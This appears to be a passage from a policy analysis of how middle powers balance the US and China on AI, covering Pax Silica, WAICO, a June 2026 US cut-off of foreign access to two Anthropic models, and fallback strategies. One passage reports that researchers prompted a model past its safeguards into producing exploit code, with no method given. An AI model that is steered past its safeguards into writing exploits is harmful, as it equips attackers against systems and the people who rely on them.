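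Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said that the country "should be able to be part of both", which is good evidence that its position is a deliberate choice. But the two measures address rather different risks: the trade agreement protects Indonesia's access to the American market, while WAICO gives it a voice in AI rules and perhaps some technical help. Under a strict test, this is diversification across sectors rather than a hedge on AI. An Indonesian official might fairly reply that nickel and copper are part of the AI supply chain, so the two measures overlap more than they appear to.

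The Philippines, a U.S. treaty ally, joined Pax Silica in April 2026. In the ISEAS survey, 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents chose the United States, and the Philippines was the only country in the region where respondents expected relations with China to get worse over the next three years. In return for joining, it received a 4,000-acre economic security zone on Luzon, which Washington promotes as the coalition's first industrial hub of its kind.

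The Philippines would probably have chosen this alignment without any pressure. In mid-June, however, protesters in Manila objected that the zone would hand the country's minerals to foreign corporations and "imperialist powers". A later government that relied on those protesters' support could easily leave a non-binding declaration, but would find it much harder to withdraw from an industrial zone with foreign tenants.

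Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian states could get better terms as a group, such as advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. They have finished negotiating a digital trade agreement that could give them a shared starting point. She doubts that bargaining as a group will work, because the Philippines and Indonesia have most of the minerals and so the most to gain from separate deals, and Indonesia has already made one.

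### The Netherlands and India

The Netherlands signed Pax Silica in June, in the same week as the European Commission and Germany. Several accounts count it among the founders, including Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but Dutch representatives seem to have attended the first summit without signing. The Hudson Institute (2026) leaves the country out of its list of December signatories and names Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth signatories.

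Why the Netherlands waited is unclear. Elcano argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position, and that the United States regards a divided Europe as easier to manage. The Netherlands at least did not sign alone. Signing was not hedging, because the Dutch took no opposite step towards China on AI, and ASML's remaining Chinese sales are ordinary trade.

Membership didn't soften the dispute over the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government rejected five months after signing the declaration. Dutch controls on ASML have cost far more than any declaration could, so the signature adds almost no information about the country's views.

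Shortly after adopting a package of laws on the EU's "tech sovereignty", the European Commission presented its signature as a contribution to that goal in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and wants countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States. The two sides thus signed the same text for partly contradictory purposes. Japan's stated reason, cooperation among like-minded countries on economic security, is closer to the American one (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026).

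India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, two months after the founders signed. It brought chip design engineers and mineral processing plants. A March paper from the Carnegie Endowment notes that the Indian press took Pax Silica for a semiconductor group and that some commentators expected a club whose members could control chokepoints, though the State Department had always described it as mainly about AI.

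After the June 2026 cut-off, India asked Washington for assurances that it would not happen again, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration anyway. It has not joined WAICO. India has its own rivalry with China, including a disputed border, so it probably lost nothing by staying out, and American pressure isn't needed to explain its decision. India is trying to reduce the risk from its American partner by bargaining with Washington, which is a reasonable policy but not hedging between the two powers.

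### Alignment or cheap insurance

Israel and Qatar both signed the Pax Silica Declaration despite their deeply hostile relationship. Helberg cites this as proof that shared supply chains can matter more than shared ideology. It also suggests that the declaration requires little, since both governments could accept it without changing any policy.

For most members, joining Pax Silica takes little more than a minister's trip to Washington. In return, they hope for earlier warning, easier licences or a better hearing when American policy changes. So far the benefits look small too. Membership earned nobody advance notice of the June cut-off, and it did not spare the Dutch the MATCH Act. A government can still be right to join, since it takes so little effort, as long as it does not rely on membership for protection.

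If Washington made governments choose between Pax Silica and WAICO, those that value both would lose the benefits of one. Governments that value WAICO more would leave Pax Silica. Japan, which wants nothing from WAICO, would lose nothing. Membership in Pax Silica would therefore become better evidence of alignment, but mostly because the demand would drive out states whose alignment was already in doubt. Washington has the most reason to court these states, which Kyle Chan of Brookings calls "swing countries".

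An exclusivity rule that covered only memberships would also miss a good deal of hedging, because companies and agencies can hedge without joining anything. In September Humain, the Saudi state company that American officials had cleared to buy Nvidia's best processors, launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications" while it stays close to Washington on chips and standards. Extending the rule to models would cover both cases, but it would also reach far into the private sector of countries that have already signed everything Washington has asked them to sign.

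Adopting common export controls or ratifying WAICO's agreement would show more about a country's alignment than another round of signatures. The working group on technology security that the ten governments proposed in San Francisco could produce such controls, and a member that adopted them would be making a sacrifice for its alignment. WAICO's members still have to approve its agreement through their own procedures. If Kazakhstan wants to reassure Washington without offending Beijing, it can keep its signature on the agreement and delay ratification.

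## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

Thirteen days before the June summit of Pax Silica, the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including citizens of every partner in the coalition, from using two new Anthropic models. The ban lasted 18 days. It grew out of a dispute over one company's safeguards, and nothing public suggests that officials were targeting allies. But middle powers now knew that Washington was able and willing to withdraw a model overnight.

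### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model on 7 April and offered it only to selected customers, because it surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Fortune (2026) reports. By June, organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, had access to Mythos to check their own systems, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026).

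On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly called the treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had declined (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)).

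On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

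The department never published the order. It cited national security but gave Anthropic no details, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export control law, under which the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never against everyone who was not American. Export experts also doubted that the law applied, since foreign users reach a model remotely and nobody ships them anything.

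Anthropic disputed both the grounds for the order and its method. It said that in its own tests weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied allies a capability they could get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the concern had some basis, since British government testers had announced on 9 June that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours.

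On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had also agreed to cooperate on safeguards for future models and to report malicious activity, but he kept the right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

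Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the cut-off, so few users can have come to depend on it, although British politicians complained that hospitals and companies had lost it overnight. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 for defence lost more. The formal controls on it had ended by July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have it.

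### What allied governments said and did

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). He also called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

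Britain asked for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that it was "not for me to talk about" American export control decisions. The minister pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI that was planned before the ban, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware.

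Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed nobody, but said Canada would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify". French President Emmanuel Macron was blunter, warning that Europeans would not buy American models if somebody could "just flip the switch" overnight, as quoted in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

Macron was also trying to regain access. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, and several of them raised it with Lutnick over dinner. Macron pursued the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected that such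 a scheme would increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without. Governments outside the G7 had good reason to worry about that, but those at the summit mostly wanted access for themselves.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended the summit, called for "broad and inclusive" access. India then turned to alternatives. S. Krishnan, the senior official at its IT ministry, said India still wanted to join Glasswing but "cannot wait for that process". The ministry had started testing critical government software with other models, which Krishnan rated 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos, and was speeding up work on Indian ones (Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*).

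Of these governments, India made the clearest change of policy. The EU had proposed its package of laws on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order. Its next large step was a call on 30 July for bids to build AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money. In early 2025 the Commission had spoken of €20 billion for the same programme, and Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk. One might have expected the EU to spend more if it had come to see the United States as less reliable.

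The gap between what European politicians said in June and what their governments had paid for by the autumn is wide, even allowing for innocent explanations. Budgets take longer than a summer to change, the ban ended before most parliaments could have debated a response, and the risk may have seemed smaller once access returned.

### Abandonment or collateral damage

The cut-off only just counts as abandonment in the broad sense of withheld support. Nobody had promised Britain or Japan access to a particular model, but their companies had assumed they could buy what American companies sold.

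The order treated all foreign countries alike, barring a British hospital as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Britain had sent testers to examine the models before release, given its AI institute a name Washington liked and joined Pax Silica as a founding member, but it received no exemption. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also lost access, despite their role in chipmaking.

One member of the Lords defended Washington, saying that officials had acted quickly on a security flaw with the legislation available, had no hidden agenda, and had in effect cut off American companies too. The legal point is a good one, since export control law concerns foreigners and a rule based on nationality may have been the fastest option. But the rule did not fit the stated problem very well, because a trick that gets past a model's safeguards works equally well for an American criminal. If officials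 were mainly worried about Chinese or Russian agencies, that would explain a ban on some foreigners but not on all.

Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of its models. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban "Britain (and every other non-American on Earth)" from the best models.

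An ally that Washington cuts off by accident is in some ways worse off than one it cuts off on purpose, because loyalty can lower the chance of deliberate abandonment but does little against a decision in which nobody considered the ally. This is close to the case of the erratic protector described earlier, where an ally gains little by showing support. In the earlier calculation of when to hedge, hedging was a poor idea if it made a cut-off more likely. Under the June order, governments that had hedged lost access on the same day as those that had not, so hedging did not affect the risk.

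The loss, however, was small. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks and covered two models, and foreigners could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products. A government could reasonably conclude that a cut-off was more likely than it had thought but less damaging. Whether it should pay for a fallback then depends on how much worse it expects the next cut-off to be.

### Thirty-five signatures during the ban

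On 25 June, while the ban was still in force, the State Department announced that 35 governments had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He did not answer questions from The National about Anthropic, but said Washington was managing the release of its best models carefully so that attackers could not use them against "friends and partners". A State Department representative said American dominance and the protection of critical technology were compatible, and the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding".

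Allies may have signed because they feared losing access and wanted to show goodwill. If so, the ban should have brought in governments that had been holding back. The best candidate is the EU, which joined Pax Silica itself that week after France had at first opposed it. But the Commission presented the step as part of its plans for sovereignty, no public evidence ties France's change of mind to the ban, and Macron's language that month gave little sign of fear.

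Most governments had probably already agreed to come. Diplomats rarely negotiate a text among 35 governments in under two weeks, and the summit was the second in a planned series. Cancelling would have publicly insulted Washington while several of them were asking it for a favour.

Probably the most important factor is how little signing required. The statement contains no binding duty, and one of its aims is wider access to computing power, which the signatories already wanted. Governments that sign undemanding texts in good times and bad reveal little about whether they are afraid by signing one in a bad month. A major concession soon after the ban would be better evidence of fear, and none is visible. In November, India signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is also non-binding. The Dutch refused the MATCH Act the same month.

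### Five fallbacks

Governments that want protection against another cut-off have several options, most of which predate the ban. In February 2026, Chatham House grouped them into four approaches: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one power, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining suppliers. Building a national model can be part of more than one of these approaches.

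Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue that the best choice depends on how fast frontier AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" is. They combine these factors into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy. Developers learn to prevent distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to keep the best systems at home. The three see the beginnings of this in June, when the government also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

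**A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need.** According to the Carnegie paper, this kind of leverage is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. The minister told the Lords that the British government defines sovereignty this way too, as having technologies "that no one else can live without". But such positions take decades to build and are easy to sell. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Strong positions also protected no one from the June ban, which ended after 18 days. They may still help a government bargain in a longer dispute, because a supplier needs time to use its leverage.

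**A middle power can align with the United States in return for guaranteed access.** Chatham House cites the UAE, which gave up hopes of independence for American chips and data centres on good terms. It recommends written agreements that specify access and the conditions for suspending it, but acknowledges that alignment "is not a hedge" but a bet on one power. The June order showed that the guarantee must come from Washington, since a contract with Anthropic would not have protected access when the company had to obey its own government. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer, wants India to ask for "allied-tier treatment" or a transparent scheme based on Pax Silica. But British diplomats made no progress, even though they already had what most people would call allied-tier treatment.

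Two proposals call for middle powers to pool resources. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore share computing power (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Brookings has a more detailed plan, called "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing clusters and chip stockpiles while each controlled its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the software as well as what it costs. Public bodies would commit to buying the resulting products, which would give the companies that make them a market.

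Pooling is probably the best answer in principle and the hardest to carry out. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and acknowledges that the plausible sources of money add up to tens of billions. EU members would have to agree unanimously on changes to the budget, and they already compete over where to put data centres. Washington might also respond with conditions on chip exports or pressure through defence ties. China presents a different difficulty, since it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

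One response to the cut-off is to build a national model. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, said that Britain could train its own for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to look into it. A model at that price might serve government departments well, but it would be far worse than Mythos at finding software flaws, the ability at stake in June. Anton Leicht has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, which they could afford only by pooling their money. Most national models also run on Nvidia chips, so they protect against losing access to American models but not against American restrictions on chips.

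The sceptics have their strongest case here. Helberg has dismissed digital sovereignty as backward, and a Brookings report written independently of him calls independence across the whole AI supply chain "structurally infeasible for almost any country". *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published four months before the ban, advises countries to compete at putting frontier AI to good use in government and the economy. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, similarly argues that a gap of a few percentage points may not justify an all-out race. A country that funds a mediocre model must spend heavily every year, whereas the ban cut off its access for 18 days. These arguments weaken if the next cut-off lasts longer. Helberg's alternative is to rely on partnership with the United States, as Britain was doing when the ban began.

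**Using Chinese open-weight models** is the cheapest option and was the only one ready in June. Indian companies began looking at GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian consultant, warned that Washington might see widespread adoption as a political signal. Many governments also distrust Chinese software, and Lord Tarassenko ruled it out "for obvious reasons".

China may also restrict foreign access to its AI. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, AsiaOne reported. The draft would cover restricted models that Chinese companies deploy abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology already public and make licences easier to get for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. The draft would therefore not end foreign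 access to Chinese open-weight models, but it would give officials in Beijing a legal means of limiting it.

The table sets out what would probably happen to each fallback if a power withdrew something else. The entries are inferences.

| Fallback | Washington withdraws models | Washington withdraws chips | Beijing stops releasing open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain link | Some bargaining power, no substitute | Some bargaining power, no substitute | Little effect |
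| Guaranteed American access | Fails if Washington breaks its promise | Fails if Washington breaks its promise | Little effect |
| Pooled models and stockpiles | Works, at lower quality | Works until the stockpile ages | Little effect, unless it builds on Chinese models |
| National model | Works, at much lower quality | Works on existing chips | Little effect, unless it builds on a Chinese model |
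| Chinese open-weight models | Works, below the frontier | Works on existing chips | Downloaded versions keep working but fall behind |

No option in the table protects against every risk. A government that is most worried about losing access to chips should stockpile them, whichever model it plans to run.

### Whether hedging can last

Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the skills to combine suppliers and face no immediate existential threat, though many Japanese officials would dispute that Japan faces no such threat. Its definition of hedging is looser than the one used here, since its Japanese example combines American chips and cloud services with domestic models and involves no contested link to China. Much of what governments called hedging after June fits only this looser definition. India's ministry was replacing one model with others,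 and Canada wanted more than one option.

This milder protection will last as long as good alternatives exist. Krishnan's estimate of 60 to 70 percent is one rough measure of their quality, though it may overstate it. The gap might hardly matter in ordinary office work, but a defender whose model finds two thirds of the flaws is still exposed to an attacker whose model finds the rest.

Hedging in the strict sense, between the United States and China, also depends on the two powers themselves. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government which expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems from third countries as well as from its rival. There are signs of this in Washington. On the day the ban ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Under an executive order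 of early June, developers can offer such models to the government for up to 30 days before their trusted partners get them. Even without a ban, foreign customers will often be among the last to get access.

If both powers restrict their best models, even a country on good terms with each may be unable to buy what it wants. The restrictions will matter much less if the frontier premium stays small, because the country can then download something nearly as good. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Older and Chinese models could repeat what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, but in July the best American models got much further than Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack.

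Companies may settle part of the question before governments do. A firm that switches models has to test the new one, retrain staff and sometimes get new regulatory approval, so it is unlikely to switch back soon after access returns. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by use, according to industry estimates. Some of the customers who left in June will still be running Qwen or GLM when Washington next asks India to choose. The Indian government would then have to decide whether to make them stop.
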